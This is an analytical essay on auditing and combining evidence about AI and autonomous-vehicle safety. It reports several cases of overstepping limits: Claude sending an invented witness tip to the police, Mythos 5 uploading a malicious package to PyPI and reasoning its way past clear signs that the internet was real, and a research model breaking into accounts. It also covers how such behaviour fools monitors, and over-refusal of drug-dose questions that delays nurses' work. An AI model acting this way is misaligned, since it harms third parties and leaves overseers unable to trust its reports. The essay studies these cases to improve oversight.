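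Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House, and said it was changing its training. It also built tools that, in its own tests, blocked every case in the report. Anthropic already knew those cases, so a harder test would use cases the tools' builders had never seen.

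### What one case can establish

The Philadelphia case proves that Claude can invent a witness statement and send it to the police unasked. One case is enough to refute the claim that this never happens. The case also shows how it happened and which safeguards fell short. The instructions did not mention forms, and the monitoring took ten weeks to find the tip, but an engineer can fix both problems without knowing how often such incidents occur.

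To find out how common such tips are, an auditor would also need to know how many times Claude had encountered a similar form and what it did each time.

Even when testers repeat a case many times, they measure how often a behaviour occurs only under the conditions of their test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and that the safeguards Anthropic ships with its general-release models were off. The observed rate was 21%, with a range of about 11% to 35% from sampling error alone. Neither the rate nor the range should be applied to ordinary uses of Claude, such as getting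 help with a spreadsheet.

### Testing an explanation

Anthropic examined some more serious cases in much greater depth. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation.

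In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. Investigators restarted the model from points in the middle of the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. If Mythos 5 had sincerely believed that it was in a simulation, clearer signs of the real internet should have made it stop. These signs made it more willing to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the investigators showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model reads evidence in whatever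 way justifies continuing.

In a second case, an internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the transcript, the model continued its attack most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. A reader who saw only the original transcript could easily have taken it as good evidence that the model would behave well in similar situations.

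Researchers can also use case studies to decide what to measure. In other work on misbehaving agents, Anthropic calls such cases "anchor points", because developers who have seen an agent alter records can then build a test for that behavior. After the PyPI incident, the company built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in roughly 30%. This suggests that the newer models are safer in such situations. However, the models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the rates may not carry over to the real internet.

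Anthropic's July scan for cases covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in that set while assembling files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, filtered these down to 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

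Recovering the four known incidents is a useful but limited check on the search. A search that finds half of all such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and one that finds 80% would do so 41% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against a very poor search, but a search that misses one incident in five could easily have passed. The check was also easier to pass because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like.

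### Six kinds of audit

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose six kinds of audit for deployed systems, based on the categories in NIST's survey of monitoring. An auditor could ask quite different questions about the Philadelphia tip under each:

| Kind of audit | What it examines | A question about the false tip |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Whether the system works as intended in real conditions | Did Claude carry out the task that its designers had in mind? |
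| Operational | The infrastructure around the model | Why did it take 72 days to notice? |
| Human-AI interaction | How people understand and act on the output | Would a detective have taken the tip for a witness's? |
| Safety and security | Resistance to misuse, attack and unsafe behaviour | What should have blocked the submission? |
| Compliance | Laws, regulations and the organisation's own policies | Did anyone have a duty to tell the police sooner? |
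| Large-scale impact | Effects across populations and institutions | How many other public forms receive invented reports from AI? |

Vadlamani and colleagues use "audit" broadly, and much of what they propose is statistical. They want auditors to define a property such as fairness or safety as a measurable constraint, then continuously estimate how likely the system is to violate it. This suits harms that people can define in advance. The researchers concede that safety is much harder to specify than fairness. Reading cases closely can help people decide what the constraint should be.

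Whether a system seems fair can depend on how fairness is measured, as a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, showed. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were calibrated, meaning roughly that the same score implied the same chance of reoffending in either group. Both claims could be true. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people in one group reoffend and 200 of 1,000 in another, and that the tool labels 500 and 200 of them as high risk. If 60% of the people with that label reoffend in each group, the label is equally reliable in both. But the tool has wrongly labelled 200 of the 500 people in the first group who did not reoffend (40%), and only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%). An auditor who chooses the measure after seeing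 the results can therefore choose whether the tool passes.

### Access and independence

An auditor's findings depend on how much of the system they can see. Vadlamani and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A company's staff usually have white-box access, which includes the model's internals and training data. Trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, which can include documents and controlled testing. Regulators may have white-box or grey-box access. Independent researchers and users have black-box access, so they can only give the system inputs and study its outputs. Users may still see failures that never occur in the company's tests.

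Investigators with deep access therefore tend to be less independent. Anthropic could rerun its models from the middle of a transcript, which an outsider could not have done without its help, but it was also investigating itself. Its agreement with METR is meant to provide both access and independence. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for cases that Anthropic did not choose, and employees may share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, and both parties must agree to an extension, though Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. The arrangement was useful before METR reported anything, because the fourth incident came to light while Anthropic was preparing the files.

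Control over publication matters as much as control over the cases. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but leaving out the names makes the company's account hard to check. The Philadelphia police identified themselves and could confirm the date of the tip and that nobody had forwarded it. A reasonable arrangement would let a company delay publication to allow time to fix a flaw, but not veto the auditor's conclusions. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification.

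From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any American state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If auditors only check documents against a list of duties, they could approve a company whose monitors miss most failures. They could discover failures the company did not know about if they also draw their own sample of cases and rerun some of them. An annual audit is too slow to replace incident reporting, but it can test whether a company's reports are complete.

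### Making a judgment checkable

Audits can mislead in the same way as anecdotes. An auditor can choose striking cases, interpret them to fit a favourite theory, and write so well that nobody notices. General Westmoreland's reports from Vietnam similarly presented selected figures in confident prose. Auditors can take several precautions against this that a storyteller does not.

They can publish their questions and their rule for choosing cases before they open any files. They can also have two people read the same cases separately and record their answers before discussing them. Simple percentage agreement flatters the readers when one answer is much more common than the other, because they would often agree by chance. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

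kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this invented example, two readers each answer two questions about 100 cases, and each of them says yes equally often:

| Question | Both yes | Both no | Disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a safeguard fail? | 30 | 50 | 20 | 80% | 0.58 |
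| Did the model hide what it did? | 2 | 88 | 10 | 90% | 0.23 |

The readers agreed more often on the second question, mainly because both nearly always answered no. Of the 12 cases in which at least one reader saw concealment, both saw it in only two. The auditor should review the other ten, and may need to define concealment more clearly, before reporting how often it happened.

Agreement between two readers does not prove that they are right, because the same evidence can mislead both. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Two human readers could make the same mistake. An auditor could guard against this by giving one reader the full transcript and the other only the model's actions and their results.

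An auditor should also keep a record of the explanations they rejected and the evidence against each. Anthropic did this in its September report for its original explanation of the break-ins. It restated that explanation, admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed, and described the experiments that led the company to change its view. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so a reader who still prefers the first explanation can look for evidence the company overlooked.

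## Whether the wartime critique applies to AI

Connable argued that a central score misleads when the same kind of event means different things in different places, when the people collecting the data cannot do so accurately and benefit from reporting progress, and when combining the data removes detail that people need to make decisions. Each claim depends on facts about Vietnam and Afghanistan that may not hold for software.

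### Whether an event means the same thing everywhere

Part of the wartime critique applies to AI almost unchanged, because the same count can reflect good or bad outcomes. Suppose a developer updates a model and it begins refusing more questions about drug doses. Some of those refusals may prevent an overdose in a companion app for teenagers, but in a tool for hospital nurses they delay treatment, and a nurse who gives up on the tool may guess. If refusals rise by 1,000 a week in each product, the developer cannot tell from the total of 2,000 whether the update has made people safer. Counts of flagged phrases are ambiguous too, since a question about undetectable poisons could come from a would-be murderer or a crime novelist.

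However, hospitals that use the same version of a model share its faults, whereas hamlets did not share a village chief in this way. If the model invents doses in one hospital, the others have good reason to check their own records. Stein and colleagues give the example of recruitment, where a few AI systems that screen CVs for many companies could spread the same discrimination across all of them. An applicant rejected by one of these systems may meet the same software at other companies, so applying elsewhere may not help as it could after rejection by one prejudiced manager.

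Shared faults are also a reason to count centrally, because a fault can be too rare for staff at any one site to recognise. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 appointments, and 200 hospitals each have 20,000 appointments a year. The chance that the fault occurs at any one hospital in a given year is only about 18% (1 − e^−0.2), and staff who see it once will probably take it for a fluke. Across all 200 hospitals, there should be about 40 cases a year. If staff at each hospital wrote only about what seemed important locally, nobody might notice the pattern.

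Copies of a model can behave differently because each customer adds its own instructions and tools. A developer can test whether the model or the customer's setup caused a fault by rerunning the case under other customers' instructions. If the model invents a dose in nine setups out of ten, it makes sense to count such cases across all customers. If it does so in only one, that setup is probably the cause. Advisers in Vietnam had no such test, because they could not replay an ambush in another hamlet.

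According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Connable's central argument is that the military's centralized assessment was mismatched to counterinsurgency, which is a decentralized practice. Running an AI model is partly centralized, because the developer can change it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly agreeable update in April 2025. A figure covering all users is useful for that kind of decision, but a hospital deciding whether its nurses should keep using a tool needs evidence from its own wards.

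### What logs record and what they miss

Software can log every conversation at very little cost and without relying on anyone's memory, which an adviser visiting hamlets could not do. Connable's claim that people in the field cannot collect the data is therefore mostly false when the data are records of what a model wrote or did.

The claim is still largely true of what happens after an AI system produces its output. A recruitment tool's log may contain a CV and a score but not the months of unemployment that followed, and a hospital's log may contain a note with the wrong dose but not whether a pharmacist caught it. Somebody has to follow up such cases, which takes time, just as visiting a hamlet did.

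The logs are also scattered among different companies. Stein and colleagues describe several arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who holds the conversations |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, where OpenAI develops the model, hosts it and runs the application | OpenAI |
| Duolingo Max, a language-learning product that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 | Duolingo and the model's host, though customers often expect the host to keep out of them |
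| An application that uses Mistral's model on Microsoft's servers | The application's developer and Microsoft, with the same expectation |
| A downloadable model on an organisation's own machines | That organisation alone |

In the last arrangement, the developer may not know the organisation exists. A central statistic for such a model would cover only the users who are easy to observe, much as the advisers who rated hamlets knew most about the ones they could safely reach.

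Automatic collection can also fail all at once. Advisers skipped visits individually, so some districts probably still had good data, but a single setting caused the gap in Anthropic's monitoring of its contractors.

### Who gains from good news

AI developers measure the safety of products they sell, so they have at least as much reason as the advisers to report progress. Stein and colleagues warn that monitoring can be poor when industry pays for it without suitable incentives. They also point out that governments relying on voluntary disclosure may hear mostly from cooperative companies.

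But developers face a check that the advisers did not. Outsiders can run their own tests on a released model, whereas nobody could go back to see a hamlet as it was in September 1967. If a developer exaggerates a result, somebody who repeats the test may soon embarrass it. Developers therefore have a good reason to be accurate about results that outsiders can repeat, and a weaker one for figures that come only from their private logs. Readers should probably trust the repeatable results more.

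Outside critics have incentives too. A researcher usually gets more attention for finding an alarming failure than for reporting that a model did well, and a rival company gains from bad news about a competitor. Other outsiders may have reasons to be gentle. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for an assessment that starts in December 2026. But it needs OpenAI's permission for access, and it hopes to place its staff inside more AI companies later. These incentives don't show that anyone's findings are wrong, but they do mean that a regulator cannot get an unbiased figure by averaging a developer's estimate with a critic's.

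Goodhart's law is a danger here too. A chatbot developer that wants fewer flags could make its model refuse to discuss suicide at all. The share of flagged conversations would fall, but people in crisis would lose a source of help.

This danger may be greater for AI than it was for armies, because a developer can train a model directly against the classifier that produces the statistic. The model then learns to avoid whatever the classifier detects, which may be certain words rather than the harm itself. A developer can limit the problem by measuring with a second classifier, or a panel of human readers, that is never used in training.

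### Whether anyone can reopen the total

The Pentagon had both totals and local detail during the Vietnam War, but it had no good way to connect them. Its assessment office produced more than 50 reports. In the NATO volume edited by Williams and colleagues, Connable judges the reports made up mainly of charts the least relevant and the detailed studies of local problems the most relevant. But even those studies provided only operational intelligence, not long-range strategic insight.

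Developers can keep monitoring statistics together with the conversations they summarize. If the share of flagged conversations jumps, staff can read a sample to see whether the model has become worse or a news story has led users to ask more harmless questions that get flagged. During the Vietnam War, an official in Saigon who doubted a hamlet's rating could look up the worksheet, but it might contain only another number, entered by an adviser who had since gone home.

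A developer can examine the cases behind a statistic only if it has kept the conversations and has permission to read them. Privacy rules and customers' contracts often prevent that, and systems such as Clio deliberately show analysts groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Composite scores add to the difficulty. If a score out of 100 combines refusals, flags and incident reports, readers can't trace a two-point fall to a particular set of cases unless the developer also publishes the parts.

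The critique is therefore a strong argument against giving an AI system a single safety score, but a much weaker one against counts that can be traced to the individual cases.

### More conversations than people can read

Written judgments also have difficulties when applied to AI, including the number of conversations to read. At two minutes each, a billion conversations would take 33 million hours to read, or a year's work for about 18,500 full-time readers.

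The reading is more manageable if the organisations that use a model share it. If 10,000 organisations each read a random 100 of their own conversations a month, each would need a little over three hours. Together they would read a million conversations, and the readers would know the setting. If each organisation then wrote a one-page report, the developer would receive 10,000 pages a month, which two full-time staff could just about read at two minutes a page.

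Random samples this small would miss most rare failures, so the organisations would also have to read conversations that users or classifiers had flagged. Consumer chatbots present a more basic obstacle, because there is often no organisation between the developer and the user. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT at night has no equivalent of a district adviser. For these products, the developer would need a substitute, such as a panel of users who agree to share their conversations and answer questions about what happened next.

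### Machine-written summaries as a layer

Developers can also have a language model read the transcripts and write the summaries. A model can apply the same instructions to millions of conversations, and it has no career incentive to distort the summaries. But it may share the faults of the system whose transcripts it summarises, especially if both come from the same developer.

Clio's models were evasive about harmful topics, and Mythos 5's written reasoning would have misled some of Anthropic's new monitors. A summary that repeats an agent's own explanation has the same weakness as General Westmoreland's reports on his own campaign, because both rely on the account of the party being judged.

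Adding a second model as a checker helps less if the two tend to miss the same cases. If each model misses a share *m* of failures, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

| Correlation between misses | Share of failures that both models miss, if each misses 20% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 20% |

A developer that assumed the two models' misses were independent would expect the second model to catch four-fifths of the failures the first one missed. If the misses had a correlation of 0.5, it would catch only two-fifths. Staff can estimate the correlation by planting known failures among ordinary transcripts, though this works only for kinds of failure they have thought of.

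Developers can reduce the overlap by using a model from another company, or by showing the second model an agent's actions without its reasoning. People should still read a random sample of transcripts, including some that the models did not flag. It seems safest to use a machine-written summary as an index for finding cases, and to leave the written judgment to a named person, who can call the nurse and ask what happened to the patient.

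### What a layered report for AI could look like

An AI version of Connable's proposal might have four levels. The hypothetical scheme in this table applies the military rules to AI.

| Level | What it writes | Numbers it attaches | What it admits not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation using the system, such as a hospital | What went wrong, and what happened to the people involved | Number of uses, complaints, errors in a random sample of records | Harms that appear later or elsewhere; why the model failed |
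| Developer's product team | Which problems recur across customers, and what recently changed | Failures per use for each version and type of customer; the classifiers' error rates | What happens at customers that send no reports or keep their own logs |
| Developer's safety staff | Whether the model itself is at fault, how bad the failure could become, and whether the planned repair is enough | Results of rerunning cases, and upper limits from samples with no failures | Failures that no detector covers; whether the model behaves differently when it detects monitoring |
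| Regulator | Whether to allow, restrict or investigate the use | Incident reports, usage by sector, and its own check of flagged conversations | What companies have withheld, and systems outside its powers |

After the update that made the model refuse more questions about doses, the hospital reports that refusals rose from 1% to 4% of nurses' questions and delayed treatment for six patients. It does not know whether other hospitals have the same problem, but the product team finds the rise at 30 hospitals and recommends reversing the update. The safety staff disagree because the update also stopped the companion app from giving overdose instructions, and they propose looser rules for hospitals only. A total of refusals across all products would have hidden this disagreement. If the case reaches the regulator, its staff can read all three views and ask whether the looser rules would be easy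 to abuse.

Dissent would need firm rules, because each level partly depends on the one above. As in the military version, reports from below would stay unedited. Anyone who rejected the hospital's main conclusion would also have to tell the hospital why, and the hospital could reply. The safety staff could send an objection directly to the board, and the hospital could send one to the regulator, so that a manager who disliked a warning could not stop it.

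The military could attach original records to its reports more easily than hospitals can, because hospitals cannot freely send patients' records to a software company. A hospital could instead keep the records and include a reference that authorised investigators can use to find them. Hospitals may also fear that an honest report will help somebody sue them. A regulator could offer some protection for prompt reports, as American aviation does, but this would be hard to reconcile with an injured patient's right to the facts.

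### The nearest thing to a trial

No AI company or regulator has published a trial of a complete layered report, but a few arrangements resemble parts of one. The clinical project that linked each clinician's comment to an investigation and an outcome is fairly close to the two lowest levels of such a report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November 2026 that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its safety work from inside the company. Under the terms Transluce has published, its staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, with access to a few models, their unedited reasoning and many past transcripts.

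Several of the terms match the rules of a layered report. Transluce writes its own report and has editorial control over it. It will state publicly which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which builds in a place for Transluce to admit what it does not know. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

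Other terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, Transluce is allowed to say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same complaint but welcomes the pilot, because the partners are credible and OpenAI accepted them voluntarily.

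The pilot examines the company's internal tests and not the experience of people who use the product. For a test of layered reporting, this is a larger gap than the pilot's level of access. The pilot adds an independent layer near the top, with no reports from the field beneath it. Its results also cannot be judged before 2027.

### Protection for people who report

Attaching the original reports protects a warning only if someone has written it down. Whether staff write one down depends partly on what they think will happen to them if they do, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows.

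OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of that month. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Wang was a programme manager.

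OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called the violations a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals "were about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, but did not disclose the specific violations or connect them to METR or the breach.

The three gave a different account in a joint letter on 8 October and in separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni was working with other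 companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. In the letter, the three say that Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and deny leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three have an interest in defending their conduct. A company also has to be able to enforce confidentiality. If it couldn't, it would probably show sensitive material to fewer employees and outside assessors, and everyone's reports would get worse.

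The dismissals could still make staff less candid even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. An employee who knows only that the company dismissed METR's main technical contact, and that he blames his conversations with METR, may tell the next assessor less. The three former employees claim in their letter that staff are already "afraid to speak", but they no longer work there, and nobody has published a survey of current staff. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or narrow auditors' access. OpenAI has since continued the work, naming METR as one of its four assessors.

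Companies could make such disputes less damaging by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, what staff may tell the assessor and whom they should ask when unsure. They could also let an independent reviewer examine the dismissal of anyone whose job includes reporting on safety. The reviewer could read the confidential evidence and publish only whether it supported the stated reason. If OpenAI's reasons were good, such a review would have let it show that to its remaining staff without disclosing secrets.

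## Combining evidence that disagrees

Even honest and complete evidence can conflict. In November 2026, there was strong statistical evidence that Waymo's driverless taxis injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had found that the taxis' freeway driving was an imminent hazard. An evaluator could combine such evidence in at least four ways: by calculating a composite score, updating a probability, building a structured argument called a safety case, or writing a judgment.

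### How both findings about Waymo can be sound

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

Waymo did this analysis itself, so its choices are worth checking. For example, it raised the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate falls to about 2.6 and the reduction to about 74%, which is still large. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research body, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024 (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). But IIHS took the mileage from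 Waymo and the crashes from reports that the companies had filed, so its study is a good check on Waymo's method but a weaker one on Waymo's data.

The freeway evidence is a series of incidents. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo suspended freeway trips earlier in 2026 and recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 incidents in closed construction zones. Waymo later resumed the trips. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's next recall filing listed eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The DMV's restriction took effect on 11 November. The department found that the hazard persisted despite earlier corrective actions, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

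These findings are compatible because they concern different roads, events and dates. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles. A car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody does not appear in a count of injury crashes, even if people are working in that lane. The crash data end in June, several months before the latest incidents.

None of the eleven recent incidents involved a collision, which is only mildly reassuring. If each had carried a 20% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 9% chance (0.8¹¹) of seeing none.

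The crash comparison is the better evidence for deciding whether the cars should carry passengers on city streets, while the incidents are better evidence for decisions about freeways. The DMV's decision fits both, since it closed the freeways to Waymo but let it keep operating on city streets. However, city streets have closed lanes too. The low injury rate suggests the fault has not hurt many people there, but a regulator should still ask how often the cars enter closed lanes.

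### A composite score

To build a composite score, an evaluator chooses several measures, converts them to a common scale, gives each a weight and adds them up. An overall harm rate is a simple version, in which each group's weight is its share of use. It can improve while one group's risk gets much worse, as in this invented chatbot with a million conversations a year:

| | Conversations | Harms, year 1 | Harms, year 2 | Rate per 100,000, year 1 | Rate per 100,000, year 2 |
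|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 50,000 | 5 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| Adults | 950,000 | 95 | 35 | 10 | 3.7 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 60 | 10 | 6 |

The overall rate falls by 40% while the rate among minors rises fivefold. Minors have a weight of 5% in the overall rate only because they have 5% of the conversations. If an evaluator gave them a weight above about 14%, perhaps because society owes children more protection, the weighted rate would rise instead.

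Waymo's 82% reduction is also an average. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and the ranking of cities depends on the measure. Waymo's cars have more injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta (0.81) than in Phoenix (0.56), but the reduction relative to human drivers is larger in Atlanta because human drivers there crash much more often.

Scores are most useful for deciding which products to look at first, as a regulator responsible for 300 of them must. Fixing the weights in advance also makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when used to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. Choosing which products to inspect is a way of allocating resources, so the regulator should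 also inspect a few randomly chosen products with good scores. It could guard against the problem in the table by setting a limit for each group that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

### Bayesian updating

In Bayesian updating, an evaluator starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before seeing the evidence. They convert the prior to odds and multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio for each source. This ratio is the probability of the source's evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

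Suppose the claim is that an assistant causes more than ten serious harms per 100,000 conversations, and the evaluator's prior is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Three sources then arrive, each favouring danger by 3 to 1. If they are independent:

odds = 1/4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, so probability = 6.75 ÷ 7.75 = 87%

The answer is very different if some of the sources repeat the same story:

| Relationship between the sources | Odds of danger | Probability of danger |
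|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 6.75 | 87% |
| Two repeat one story and the third is independent | 2.25 | 69% |
| All three repeat one story | 0.75 | 43% |

Reports of AI incidents often share an origin. One lawsuit can produce a newspaper article, a record in the AI Incident Database and another in the OECD's monitor. An evaluator should trace each source to the original event and count the events. The evaluator should also check whether favourable results rely on the same data. If Waymo had overstated its mileage, both its own result and the insurance institute's would be too favourable.

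The method helps mainly because it makes people ask how likely the evidence would be if the system were safe. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably face a lawsuit over a death even if it is unusually safe, so one such lawsuit should barely change the odds that it is unsafe.

The method's main weakness is that the ratios are usually guesses. The three independent sources give 67% if the ratios are 2 instead of 3, and 59% if the ratios stay at 3 but the prior is 5%. The method also requires a precise claim. Someone who started with "Waymo is unsafe" and multiplied in both the city crash data and the freeway incidents would get a middling probability that wouldn't help them decide about either kind of road.

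### A safety case that field evidence can defeat

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from a main claim, divides this into narrower claims, and attaches evidence to each. A fact that undermines a claim is called a defeater. This simplified case for Waymo's freeway service is invented, but the evidence in the last column is real:

| Claim | What would defeat it | Position in late November 2026 |
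|---|---|---|
| The cars stay out of closed lanes | Repeated entries | Defeated by eleven incidents in under six weeks |
| The changes after the earlier recall fixed the problem | New entries with the same cause | Probably defeated, unless the new incidents had another cause |
| A car that enters a closed lane endangers nobody | A collision or a near miss with a worker | Not defeated, but eleven incidents without a collision are weak support |

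The 271 million city miles are not in this table because they support a different claim. Keeping the claims separate prevents a large amount of good evidence about one thing from outweighing bad evidence about another, as it can in a composite score. Waymo similarly says its crash data are not meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough". It decides that before release, partly through its own safety case, and then uses the crash data to check whether the process worked.

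How much evidence it takes to disprove a claim depends on how the claim is worded. A single case of a self-driving car entering a closed lane disproves the claim that the fleet's cars never do so. It may not disprove the claim that they enter fewer than one closure in 10,000, and testing that claim requires a count of the closures they encountered.

Researchers have written more about building safety cases for AI than about revising them after release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats a safety case as ongoing work that developers may have to revise when someone finds a clever way around a model's safeguards. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) offers a way to prioritize defeaters, but leaves for future work how to update a case's probabilities using monitoring data. Almost a year later, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction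 for AI Systems* (2026) still listed basic obstacles: live systems produce too much evidence, revising an argument automatically is computationally hard, and there are no common standards for such revisions.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) may offer the most practical proposal, a standard record for each possible defeater. In the paper's example, drops in confidence delayed a small drone's evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights, breaking a two-second limit on reacting to what it had detected. The card records the expertise needed to assess the problem, the phase in which it emerged and how to mitigate it. The paper recommends starting with projects where one team builds a system and another maintains it, because the maintainers can then recognise a problem that the builders foresaw. The cards help an organisation remember what would undermine its argument, but somebody still has to judge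 whether the evidence is strong enough.

Safety cases have another weakness that better records cannot fix. The developer usually writes the case, and field evidence cannot refute a claim that the developer left out. If the case for a chatbot contained no claim about minors, a fivefold rise in harm to them might not contradict any claim in it. An outside reviewer should therefore look for missing claims as well as weak ones.

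### A reasoned written judgment

The writer of a reasoned judgment goes through these steps:

1. State the exact question and the decision that depends on it.
2. For each source, describe what it measures, where it came from and how wrong it could be.
3. Explain the disagreement, checking first whether the sources cover different harms, users, places or dates.
4. Give a conclusion with the numbers attached and a level of confidence no higher than the weakest essential estimate allows.
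5. Abstain on any part of the question that the evidence cannot settle.
6. Say what new evidence would change the conclusion.

A writer could be highly confident that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, and fairly confident that the earlier changes did not solve the freeway problem. They should not judge whether Waymo's freeway driving is more dangerous than a person's, because the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare. The DMV could restrict the service without settling that question because it had already seen a specific failure recur.

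A written judgment can keep these three conclusions separate, but it is slow to produce and easy to slant. Two people can first work independently, as in an audit, and if they disagree, they should be able to identify a source they read differently.

The other three methods can still help whoever writes the judgment. A score can show which systems to look at, a Bayesian calculation can expose overconfidence, and a safety case can record which claims a decision relies on. But it seems best to base the final decision on the written judgment, because the other methods depend on choices (weights, ratios, the wording of claims) that somebody has to defend in words anyway.

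### When to act on a rate and when on one case

| Decision | What it should rest on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or withdraw a whole product | Its harm rate compared with the likely alternative | Waymo's city service |
| Suspend one use | One clear case, if the next could be severe | Waymo's freeway service |
| Reopen an investigation into a fix | One repeat of the failure | School-bus violations after Waymo's recall |
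| Declare that a fix works | The failure rate among new opportunities to fail | Closed lanes passed safely |
| Warn the people affected | One confirmed case | Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police |

A few cases could justify the freeway restriction partly because it was limited and easy to lift. Even a single case can justify such a response if it reveals a fault that every copy of the system shares and that could kill someone the next time it occurs. Withdrawing a whole product is different. Any product with enough users will eventually contribute to a terrible case, so a rule of withdrawing products after one death would remove even the safest ones.

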